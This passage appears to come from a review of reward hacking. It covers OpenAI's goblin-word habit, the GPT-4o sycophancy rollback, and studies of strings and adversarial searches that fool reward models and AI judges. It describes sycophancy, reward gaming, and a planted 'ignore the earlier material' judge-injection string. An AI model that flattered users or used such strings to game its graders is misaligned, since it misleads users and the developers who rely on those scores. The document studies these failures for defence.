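OpenAI calls the source of the problem a "reward signal" and does not say whether it was a reward model trained on preference pairs, an AI judge with a description of the personality in its prompt, or something else. Either of the first two would fit the account. If it was a reward model, the people or models that labelled its data may have favored creature metaphors, or the pairs may not have settled how to score them and the preference came from how the network generalized. If it was an AI judge, there may have been no preference pairs, and the bias would have come from what the judge had already learned about how a playful nerd sounds.

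The goblins are good evidence that a reward in a commercial training run can favour a feature nobody thought to check. It isn't clear that a reward model was involved, though, so they are not evidence about how reward models extrapolate beyond their preference data.

### How the habit spread and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without it. The company tracked how often creature words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to those without it, which is plausible because the same weights produce both.

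OpenAI also describes a slower route through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example text. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples, so if outputs that mention goblins score well and are reused this way, the next round of training teaches the model to treat mentions of goblins as normal writing. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

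This second route also weakens the KL penalty. If developers build the reference policy from data that often mentions goblins, that reference policy will readily mention them too, and the penalty will no longer discourage goblin mentions.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words then became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses. It also removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy setting. Employees noticed as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt. The instruction, which appears in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures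 unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request.

A filter or a ban covers only the words on its list. Pang and colleagues expected that banning one overused word in their translation model would push the policy towards another, and the same could happen with whimsical metaphors. Removing the reward should work better, provided that no other reward encourages the same habit and that filtering removed most of the examples already in the data.

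The goblins are a *rare* escape, since the model could always have written them but seldom did. More sampling alone would not have caught them, because the fault was in how often the word came up, which nobody can judge from a single response. OpenAI points out that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, and a rater comparing two answers might reasonably prefer the one that had it. An audit that scores responses one by one could therefore include several goblins and still find nothing wrong.

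Comparing word frequencies between a new model and its predecessor might have caught the habit without anyone guessing the word. OpenAI in effect did this in November, but only for words somebody had suggested. It says the investigation led to new tools for auditing model behaviour but does not describe them.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A year earlier, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring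 the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI gave two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, it blamed too much focus on short-term user feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called that explanation "relatively thin" and compared the second, longer one to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

According to the longer account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight, for such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been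 limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably favoured agreeable answers.

Changes that pass separately might fail in combination. Suppose the primary signal lowers the reward for a flattering answer by 1 point, and two new signals each raise it by 0.6. The net change is −0.4 with one new signal and +0.2 with both. At β = 0.1, adding one signal cuts the odds of a flattering answer to about one fiftieth of what they were under the reference policy, while adding both makes them about seven times as high. Someone who tested each new signal separately would have seen very little flattery.

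As with the goblins, OpenAI doesn't say what kind of scorer it used. Reinforcement learning produces new answers that no user has rated, so something must have predicted which button people would press. That was presumably a model trained on past clicks, which would make it a reward model, though perhaps not one trained on pairs of answers.

### Why the checks passed

The update went through four kinds of check before release.

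| Check | Outcome | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | Any measure of sycophancy |
| A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users | Users seemed to like it | Signals detailed enough to show sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt the model was slightly off | An explicit instruction to look for sycophancy |
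| Safety evaluations, mostly of harm by malicious users, with some high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch | Any measure of sycophancy |

Most of the audits discussed so far fail because they sample responses from somewhere other than the trained policy. The A/B test used the trained policy itself, on real users' questions, so people saw the kind of responses the update would produce after release. It still missed the problem because it measured the wrong thing. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers and patterns of use, and the new reward was also based on those clicks. A user who enjoys flattery will reward it in both training and the test, so the test could not show that the reward was wrong. Gao and colleagues' gold model had a similar limit, since it could share the proxies' mistakes.

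The staff who tested the model by hand used a different standard, and theirs was the only check to give any warning, though a vague one. Some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Sycophancy was a known risk before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk in that model for a while, and its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Benchmarks for AI judges also test for flattery by name. The case is therefore partly a failure to measure a known problem, since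 OpenAI had no release test for it. It comes closest to an *extreme* escape, because ordinary helpful answers already contain some agreement and encouragement, and the update pushed both further than people wanted.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to treating behavioural issues such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. In its first account, it had also promised to revise how it collects feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more.

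These changes make a repeat of the April failure less likely. But a sycophancy evaluation is not designed to detect a habit of mentioning goblins, which reached users about half a year later. The commitment to act on qualitative impressions is more general, and user complaints and one researcher's observation first alerted OpenAI to the creature words.

### Nonsense that GPT models rate highly

A third case comes from Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich who tests how OpenAI's models judge literary writing. In August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out, he published an experiment and a theory about the model's own fiction, which he found full of impressive-sounding phrases that made no sense. He suggested that OpenAI had optimized GPT-5 to write text that other language models rate highly, whether or not people find it coherent.

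The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes a later, broader version of Heilig's test. He starts with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then writes increasingly far-fetched versions using words from categories such as parts of the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. The model rates each version out of 10 for literary quality, and he repeats the test many times. The most far-fetched versions include phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

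Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on. When Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and asked the models to evaluate them, the nonsense could push the verdict in either direction. The work had not been peer reviewed when AFP reported it. AFP's report gives no average scores and mentions no human raters, so readers can't tell from it how large the effect is or how far the models differ from people. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, told AFP that he wasn't sure human readers were so very different.

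Shevlin sees a practical risk in processes where AI does the judging with little human oversight, such as when academic journals use language models to review submissions. Training against an AI judge is another such process. Given the ratings, if a developer rewarded stories with GPT-5's scores, a policy could raise its reward by writing this sort of prose, as long as it could find the phrases.

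Heilig's theory that this happened to GPT-5 goes well beyond what his ratings show. He has no access to OpenAI's training process, and a test showing that a model rates certain phrases highly cannot show why it does. A model that has learned from its training text to associate dense, strange imagery with literature would write that way and also give such writing high marks, even if no AI judge had ever rewarded it. Testing the theory would require knowing which rewards OpenAI used for creative writing and whether such phrases became more common as training against those rewards went on. The goblin post includes evidence of this kind, but for a different habit.

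After the August experiment, Heilig noticed that GPT models had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a hint that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognize them. The later models may also have been exposed to the phrases on the web, where he had published them. Either way, the models recognized particular phrases but kept their general preference for nonsense, which GPT-5.4 still rated highly. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that close variants of their ten empty responses also fooled GPT-4o.

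Heilig's phrases are another *extreme* escape. He takes features that an auditor could easily name and adds more and more of them. One of these features, jargon, was already on Bharadwaj and colleagues' list. The last phrases on his scale are close to *alien* text, though they still use real words in roughly grammatical order. Unlike the gibberish Zhang and colleagues found, they didn't require an automated search, because one person who knew what bad literary prose looks like could write them by hand.

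### What company post-mortems can establish

Heilig's difficulty shows why company accounts matter. Only OpenAI could compare the rewards for thousands of training outputs that did and did not mention goblins, or track how often the word appeared during a training run. Its evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words is direct, and an outside researcher with only the finished model could not have found it.

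The evidence that this reward caused the whole habit is weaker. The strongest test would be to retrain the same model without the reward and count how often it mentions goblins, but OpenAI does not report doing so. GPT-5.5 doesn't provide that test, because OpenAI began training it before finding the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained the creature words. The sycophancy account is more tentative. OpenAI published it within a week of the rollback, called it an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI does not report retraining GPT-4o without the thumbs-up reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed.

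Outsiders can't check either account, because OpenAI has released neither the rewards nor the data and chooses which figures to publish. It also has reasons to prefer some explanations to others, since "too much focus on user feedback" is easier to admit than a decision to overrule its own testers. OpenAI did also admit to overruling them in the longer account.

Two post-mortems also can't establish how common such habits are. In both cases, users noticed the habit and complained. Mentions of goblins are easy to spot, and people enjoy writing about them. If a reward had instead made a model slightly overuse the word "robust", or sound a little more confident than its evidence allowed, users might not have noticed, and OpenAI would have had little reason to investigate.

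## Scoring every token and testing fixed strings

OpenAI's first check on its models' verbal tics covered only words that somebody had suggested. An auditor can avoid guessing by scoring every possible response, if the responses are short enough to list. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for one-token responses in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Some of the same researchers later found the split between "Love" and "Freedom" described earlier.

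### Every one-token response

A reward model can read only the tokens in its vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries for models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. These include words and word fragments in many languages, pieces of code, emoji and several kinds of blank space. Christian and colleagues used ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then sorted the tokens by score. Nine of the models ranked in the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters.

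Two of the ten models came from the same developer but ranked tokens quite differently. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" (4.56) and "felicity" (4.47) highest. It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest (3.36). The lowest-scoring tokens were slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of code in the Llama-based one. Christian and colleagues suspect that the Gemma-based model's low scores come from training against harmful answers and the Llama-based model's from training for helpful ones, but developers document their preference data too poorly for anyone to check.

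The top of both lists is fairly reassuring. Most of the highest-scoring tokens are words a person might give, and code fragments and other junk scored poorly.

The models disagreed more on a second test, which had human answers for comparison. On the website EloEverything, volunteers see two Wikipedia topics and say which they rank higher. Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million of these choices and had the ten reward models score the same 7,500 or so topics as answers to a similar question. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between two models was 0.55, so they would put a random pair of topics in the same order about 78% of the time. The average between a model and the volunteers was 0.29, which corresponds to the same order about 65% of the time. The top-ranked topic was "Unconditional love" for five models, but it was "Sports bra" for one and the book *Gödel, Escher,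 Bach* for another, which a hand-written audit would be unlikely to test.

### Frequency, wording and identity terms

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. For the question about the greatest thing, this link was statistically significant in eight of the ten models. Positive words are also more common in English, so Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was. The link remained in five models for "greatest", in only two when the question asked for the "best" thing, and in eight when it asked for the "worst". They suspect that the link comes from the pretrained model, which was trained to predict likely words. If so, it could reinforce the KL penalty, which also favours text that the reference policy finds likely, and make a policy's writing more generic, though they did not test this.

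Changing "greatest" to "best" barely changed the rankings. With "worst", negative words moved up, as they should, but some answers, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", scored well on both "best" and "worst". A policy could be rewarded for giving such an answer to either question.

The Llama-based model's second-lowest token was "homosexuals", below nearly all the code fragments, and "blacks" was among the lowest tokens for the Gemma-based one. These scores alone are hard to interpret, because a bare plural noun for a group of people can sound hostile and is a strange answer to the question. The comparison with the volunteers is stronger evidence. They ranked "Black people" about 200th of the 7,500 topics, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The volunteers are not a representative sample, though, and they also saw pictures of the topics. Christian and colleagues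 suggest that words for minorities appear mostly in rejected responses in the preference data, and that reward models therefore learn to penalize the words themselves. That would be the kind of causal confusion that Tien and colleagues found in their simulated robots.

### Where the list ends

With a complete list of scores for one-token answers, a developer doesn't need to bound how far training can shift the probabilities, because the formula for the best KL-penalized policy gives them directly. For example, with the Gemma-based model's scores and β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of "felicity" against "love" (score 4.34) by about 3.5.

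The method quickly becomes impractical as responses get longer. A Llama-based model with a vocabulary of 128,000 has about 16 billion possible two-token responses, and a model with a vocabulary of 256,000 has about 66 billion. At 10,000 responses a second, scoring all of the Llama-based model's one-token responses to a single prompt would take 13 seconds. Scoring all the two-token responses would take 19 days, and all the three-token responses about 6,600 years. There are about 10^10,460 possible responses of 2,048 tokens. For a thousand prompts, even the two-token responses would take 52 years.

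A complete list of scores also doesn't show which scores are wrong. Someone still has to judge the quality of 128,000 answers, and Christian and colleagues used the EloEverything volunteers and word lists from psychology as partial substitutes.

Random sampling doesn't help much with long responses either. Zhang and colleagues' random strings scored low. Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that other researchers had developed to find text that gets past a chatbot's safety training. It starts with a string of fixed length, uses the scorer's gradient to guess which token swaps would raise the score, tries them, keeps a good one and repeats.

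They ran the search on the small Gemma-based model. For the "greatest thing" question, the best three-token result was "LIFE" with some bold-formatting marks, which scored 9.4, twice as high as any single token. When they removed the request for one word and asked for the best thing ever, the search found a string about authentic love that scored 9.7 and ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" For the worst thing ever, one high-scoring string ended with a claim that it was the winner.

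These strings are ungrammatical, and a fluent policy would seldom write them. Christian and colleagues don't report what a sensible sentence scores on the same questions, so the search doesn't establish that the nonsense scores higher than good writing. The search also gave different results from different starting strings. Such a search can prove that a high-scoring string exists, but if it finds none, a better search might still succeed.

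### Phrases that raise the grade of any text

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for one string that works on every prompt. They built phrases of up to four words to append to whatever text an AI judge was grading. They added one word at a time, trying the words in an English word list and keeping the one that raised the average grade most. The search used only 40 summaries or 24 chat replies, and the judge was FlanT5-xl, a model with 3 billion parameters.

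A four-word phrase raised the average overall grade on texts that the search had not used. On a scale of 1 to 5, the grade rose from 3.73 to 4.74 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for chat replies. With the phrase attached, nearly every text ranked first among the responses to its prompt.

The same model was much harder to fool when it compared two texts. Phrases optimized for that task raised a text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues explain that a phrase that targets a grade only has to raise one number, while in a comparison it has to work against whatever the other text is. This supports the earlier guess that a judge shown both a bare opener and a full answer might well choose the answer.

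They then tried the grading phrases on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 without any further search. Phrases aimed at how well a chat reply continued the conversation worked on nearly all of them. Phrases aimed at overall quality worked less well on the stronger models, and results on summaries were mixed. None of these judges was very good to begin with. Their rank correlation with human ratings of overall summary quality was 0.52 for GPT-3.5, 0.25 for Llama 2 and 0.10 for Mistral.

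Raina and colleagues also tested a filter that flagged texts with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.70 to 0.82. Half of the test texts contained an attack phrase, so flagging every text would have scored 0.67. The defence was only modestly useful, and an attacker could weaken it further by also searching for phrases with low perplexity.

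### A constant answer that beat real models

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested "null models", which return the same text, with no real answer in it, whatever the question. They used three public benchmarks, with a late-2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. The first texts they tried contained only self-praise or a request for a high rating, and won less than 1% of comparisons with GPT-4's own answers on AlpacaEval 2.0.

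Next they wrote a string that imitates the layout of the judge's instructions. It tells the judge to ignore the earlier material, then gives a fake question that asks for no output and two empty answers. The judge then appears to face a tie and defaults to choosing the first answer, which the string has labelled as its own. A similar trick works when the answers appear in the other order. Finally, they added a prefix found by random search, using at most ten public questions and none from the benchmarks.

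| Benchmark | Measure | Handwritten string | With searched prefix | Best verified real model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Win rate against an older GPT-4 | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | Score out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval adjusts its win rates to correct for judges' tendency to favour long answers. The constant string is short, so this correction raised its win rate from 59.5% to 76.8%.

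The handwritten string hardly worked on Llama 3 judges, with adjusted win rates of 2.9% on the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.4% on the 70-billion one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models follow instructions less well than GPT-4 and so were less likely to follow the ones hidden in the answer. But a longer random search for a prefix raised both rates to about 95%. The two attacks seem to exploit different weaknesses. A stronger judge may be more open to planted instructions, while a search for odd tokens worked on all three judges. A reward model that only outputs a number has no pair of answers to mix up, so the weakness to planted instructions may not carry over to it.

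Two defences failed. Zheng and colleagues searched for prefixes using reworded versions of the judge's instructions, and these prefixes still won about 92% of the time under the original wording, with the smaller Llama 3 model as judge. A perplexity filter set to let all of GPT-4's answers through also let the handwritten string through, because it was ordinary enough text.

### How common such findings are

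*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 publications on the security of AI judges, selected from 863 that were screened. Of the 45, eight test attacks on a judge, and all eight report success. Six of these, including Raina and colleagues' study, manipulate what the judge reads during grading, while the other two tamper with its training data or grading criteria beforehand.

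The survey's eight successes out of eight don't show how often judges fail, because researchers who can't break a judge have less to publish, and the survey accepted only papers from highly ranked venues and preprints with a widely cited author. The survey also misses some successful attacks, such as the constant answers that beat the benchmarks. The table gives the survey's figures for four of the attacks on grading.

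| Attack | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text optimized against the judge | Mostly open models | Success in 89% to 99% of cases |
| Emoji inserted into harmful text | ShieldLM, a safety judge | Share flagged as unsafe fell from 71.9% to 3.5% |
| Planted instructions | Open models | Average success of 50% to 68% |
| Planted instructions | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | Average success of 27% to 44% |
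| Fifteen methods, best two | GPT-4o | Success in about 70% of cases |

The papers define success differently, so an average of these rates would not be meaningful. The survey also lists a success rate of up to about 70% for Raina and colleagues, but their main results are grades and ranks, so such a rate would depend on the threshold chosen for success.

The fifteen methods come from *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), the closest thing to a systematic retest, which covered eight defences and ten judge models. No model family was robust to every attack. Changing the judge's prompt template could shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points, according to Al Masoud and colleagues. Standard attacks had limited effect on PAI-Judge, a commercial judging system, but more elaborate combinations of attacks still worked on deployed judges.

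Other evidence of hardening is also partial. The judges that Zhao and colleagues retrained rejected nearly all of the team's ten near-empty responses, such as "Solution". In the study of planted instructions, a committee of seven judges with different architectures cut attackers' success rate to 10–19%, compared with 32–67% against individual defences. The newest judges in the survey's table date from 2025, so a developer can't infer from the published rates how a judge released in 2026 would grade the same strings, and the strings may since have appeared in some judges' training data.

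### Whether training would find the strings

The searches had advantages that a policy in training lacks. Christian and colleagues used the scorer's gradient, Raina and colleagues could try words that a sensible writer would not use, and Zheng and colleagues had read the judge's template. A policy usually has access to neither the gradient nor the template and learns only from the scores of its own responses.

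The KL penalty also affects these strings very differently. The handwritten string that fooled GPT-4 was about 200 tokens long, the same length as the improbable string described earlier, which had a KL of 921 nats. With Zhao and colleagues' small penalty weight of 0.01, a KL of that size subtracts 9.2 points, while a judge that awards 0 or 1 can add at most one point. Training with that penalty would therefore not favor the string.

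Raina and colleagues' phrases are much shorter. Four unrelated words with a probability of one in 100,000 each add 46 nats, a penalty of 0.46 points at a weight of 0.01. The phrase for chat replies raised the average grade by 1.7 points, which would exceed the penalty at that weight but not the 4.6-point penalty at a weight of 0.1. A run would never draw all four words by chance, since their joint probability is one in 10^20. But Raina and colleagues built the phrase one word at a time, and on FlanT5-xl the attacked texts' average rank improved with each added word. A run that sampled a million responses would draw the first word about ten times, and each success would make it more common. Training might therefore reach such a phrase in small steps, though Raina and colleagues did not train a policy to test this.

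Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained policies as well as testing fixed patterns. (This is a different group from the one that proposed the chi-squared penalty.) They studied checkers that decide whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches a known correct one. More than 99% of the answers that hand-written rules accepted were correct, but the rules also rejected 14% of correct answers because the format was unfamiliar. Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid in which a language model rechecks every answer the rules reject, including all empty or garbled responses.

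They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model against different versions of this hybrid. In the table, precision and recall describe the language model's verdicts on the difficult answers that the rules had rejected. The last column is the average score over six mathematics benchmarks at the best point of each run.

| Second checker | Precision | Recall | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
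| None, rules only | – | – | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3% |
| The same model, fine-tuned to check answers | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6% |

Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved checkers' scores on the static test but left some of them more open to reward hacking than untuned checkers. They saw the same thing in general science questions. In these cases, choosing the checker with the higher static score would have meant choosing the worse one for training.

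They then gave the checkers fixed patterns such as empty characters and garbled text. These easily fooled every checker that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, fine-tuned for the task or not. Checkers that give a verdict directly were much more robust. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy against one of these and found no reward hacking.

The training runs make this stronger evidence than a list of strings, because the kind of checker that resisted fixed patterns also held up under optimization, while the kind that failed on them did not. But they compare only a few runs, with one size of policy, on problems with known answers. Huang and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the trusted reward for detecting hacking during training, and near-empty responses sometimes fooled GPT-4o in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

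## Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring bad responses

Most of the exploits described so far came from a person's idea, a search that tried tokens one at a time, or an ordinary training run that went wrong. Researchers can also train a policy solely to write bad responses that a reward model scores highly.

### Rewarding a policy for disagreement

A search for high-scoring bad responses needs some sign of poor quality besides the score from the reward model under attack (the target). *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a second reward model for this. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write responses that the target scores above average and the second model scores far below average.

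They first rescale both models' scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each prompt x they also compute a threshold T(x), the target's average score for the starting policy's responses. The adversarial policy then receives one of two rewards for a response y:

- R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)
- R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

Here R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score, and C is a constant large enough that responses below the threshold always get a lower reward than those that pass it. Below the threshold, the reward increases with R₁, so training raises R₁ until the policy's responses pass. Above the threshold, the policy increases its reward most by lowering R₂.

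The weight λ is needed because two models can disagree about a good response. Suppose response A scores 3 on the target and 2 on the second model, while response B scores 0.5 and −0.5. The gap is 1 in both cases, but only B gets a bad score from one of the models. With λ = 10, A earns a reward of −17 and B earns 5.5, so the policy learns to write responses like B. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ between 8 and 12. At those values, lowering the second model's score by a tenth of a point raises the reward about as much as raising the target's score by a full point. The search therefore favours responses that score slightly above average on the target and very low on the second model, and it gains little from finding the target's highest scores.

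The adversarial policy starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trains with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward does not penalize moving away from the starting policy. Bukharin and colleagues collect the responses written during training and keep those that pass the threshold and show disagreement more than 1.96 standard deviations above normal for the starting policy.

### How often the search succeeds

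The first test followed Gao and colleagues in using a gold reward model, in this case Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a leading reward model from Nvidia. Its scores determined the labels on the preference pairs. The target and the second model were 8-billion-parameter reward models that learned from the same pairs, each in a different random order.

Under the strict criterion, an attack succeeded if the target scored the response above the starting policy's average while the gold score fell more than 1.96 standard deviations below its own average. If gold scores are roughly normal, a score that low puts a response in the worst 2.5% of the starting policy's responses. Adv-RM met this criterion on all 128 test prompts. The researchers drew four responses per prompt and counted only the one with the strongest disagreement, so not every response was necessarily an exploit.

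They also trained a policy the usual way, against the target alone, for three times as many steps as gave the best gold score. This overoptimized policy met the strict criterion on 2.9% of training prompts and 1.3% of test prompts. It met a looser criterion, which only requires the target and the gold model to disagree about which of two responses is better, about 8% of the time. Most of its responses were good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting, and were not necessarily worse than the starting policy's.

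Unlike the models in the collapsed runs described earlier, the model in this ordinary run still wrote mostly decent answers when trained well past its best point. But the run lasted only 150 steps, and the outcome might have been different with a longer run or a weaker reward model.

Attacks that other researchers designed for text classifiers did no better. Neither swapping words for synonyms nor rewriting answers in styles such as Shakespearean English or biblical prose met the strict criterion on any prompt. These edits rarely change how good an answer is, so they seldom make the target and the gold model disagree.

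On the training prompts, the full Adv-RM method met the strict criterion 92.9% of the time. The rate fell to 73.3% without the final filter and to 16.4% with equal weights on the two models. Without the threshold it was zero, presumably because the policy could then get its reward by writing text that both models scored badly.

Bukharin and colleagues next attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs. Four annotators compared about 50 pairs of responses for each method without knowing which method had produced them. An attack succeeded if the target reward model gave the higher score to the response that people thought was worse.

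| Target | Adv-RM | Overoptimized policy | Synonym swaps | What Adv-RM found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% | Responses that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% | Responses without punctuation |

With so few pairs, the true rate behind the 100% could be about 94%, and the difference between 83% and 79% means little. But the gap between Adv-RM and the other methods is far too large to be due to chance.

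The researchers repeated the comparison with AI judges, counting a response as worse only if the judge preferred the other one in both orders. DeepSeek-R1's verdicts were fairly close to the human ones, giving success rates of 99%, 71% and 76%. Llama 405B gave 99% for the Skywork model and 82% for the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, but only 24% for the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, compared with 83% from people. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may fool AI judges too. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron is built on Llama 3.1, so it and the Llama judge may both overlook gibberish buried in long text, though nobody has tested this. A developer who relied on the Llama judge alone would have thought the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron much safer than the other two reward models.

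### A different flaw in each model

None of the three flaws requires unusual vocabulary. A language model can easily repeat its prompt or leave out full stops, and once somebody had thought of either habit, a script could test for it in an afternoon. Bukharin and colleagues didn't have to think of these habits, because neither the reward nor the filter is defined in terms of punctuation or repetition. An auditor who built a checklist from one of these models would have missed the main flaw in the others.

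Responses found by attacking one model mostly failed on the others. There was some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This is partly because the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron was the second scorer in the attacks on the other two models, so those searches selected responses that it scored very low. The attack on the 70-billion-parameter model is a fairer test because it used an unreleased Nvidia reward model as its second scorer. The responses it found still didn't work on the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron.

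The lack of transfer is encouraging for anyone who combines several reward models, because a response that exploits a flaw in only one model will score badly with the rest. But Adv-RM can only find flaws that its two models don't share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. If both models overrate a response, the search gets no reward for it and the filter discards it. Adv-RM would therefore miss the lists and overlong summaries that every member of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles overrated.

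### When disagreement is a sign of poor quality

Bukharin and colleagues used the gold model to check whether disagreement between two reward models goes with low quality. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was only −0.05 on responses from the starting policy. It was −0.70 on responses from the adversarial policy, where disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in gold score.

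Two reward models trained on the same pairs differ by small, haphazard amounts on ordinary responses, and these gaps don't show that a response is poor. Large gaps arise when a response has a feature that one model overrates and the other doesn't. In this search, the model that overrates the feature is the target, because the policy is rewarded only when the target overrates it.

The difference between the two correlations may partly reflect the much wider range of disagreement among the adversarial responses, since correlations tend to be stronger when the data cover a wider range. Bukharin and colleagues also use one symbol for both the plain gap between the models and the weighted difference in the policy's reward. At λ = 10, the weighted difference is mostly the second model's score with its sign reversed. If the correlations were calculated with that difference, then −0.70 mainly shows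 that the second model judged these responses accurately.

Some methods penalize disagreement throughout training, but the −0.05 suggests that this mostly adds noise while the policy still writes ordinary text. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is more useful for finding adversarial examples, where it is large. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* had found a modest signal on ordinary comparisons, so disagreement may be more informative for other models and data than the −0.05 suggests.

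### Retraining on what the search finds

Each adversarial response can become training data without any new human labels. The researchers pair it with one of the starting policy's better responses to the same prompt and mark the adversarial one as rejected. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, then attack the new model and repeat the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. The added pairs supply comparisons missing from the original data, as the rejected response with a repeated fragment did in the two-feature example.

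The retrained reward models were then used to train new policies. In the gold-model setup, the best gold score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was a smaller drop afterwards. With real preference data, an ordinary run reached its best point after about 80 steps, whereas a run against the retrained reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as an ordinary run did. The judges here were Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, though Nemotron had rewarded gibberish in the earlier attack.

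Performance was best with around 1,000 added adversarial pairs and got worse with more, which Bukharin and colleagues attributed to a lack of variety in the responses. The whole procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary training, 672 GPU-hours compared with 224.

The improvement barely raised the overall RewardBench score, from 83.29 with ordinary training to 83.99. Accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 61.2% to 64.0%, while accuracy on easier ones fell from 97.2% to 96.1%. A developer choosing between the two reward models by benchmark score would have had almost no reason to prefer the one that supported much longer training.

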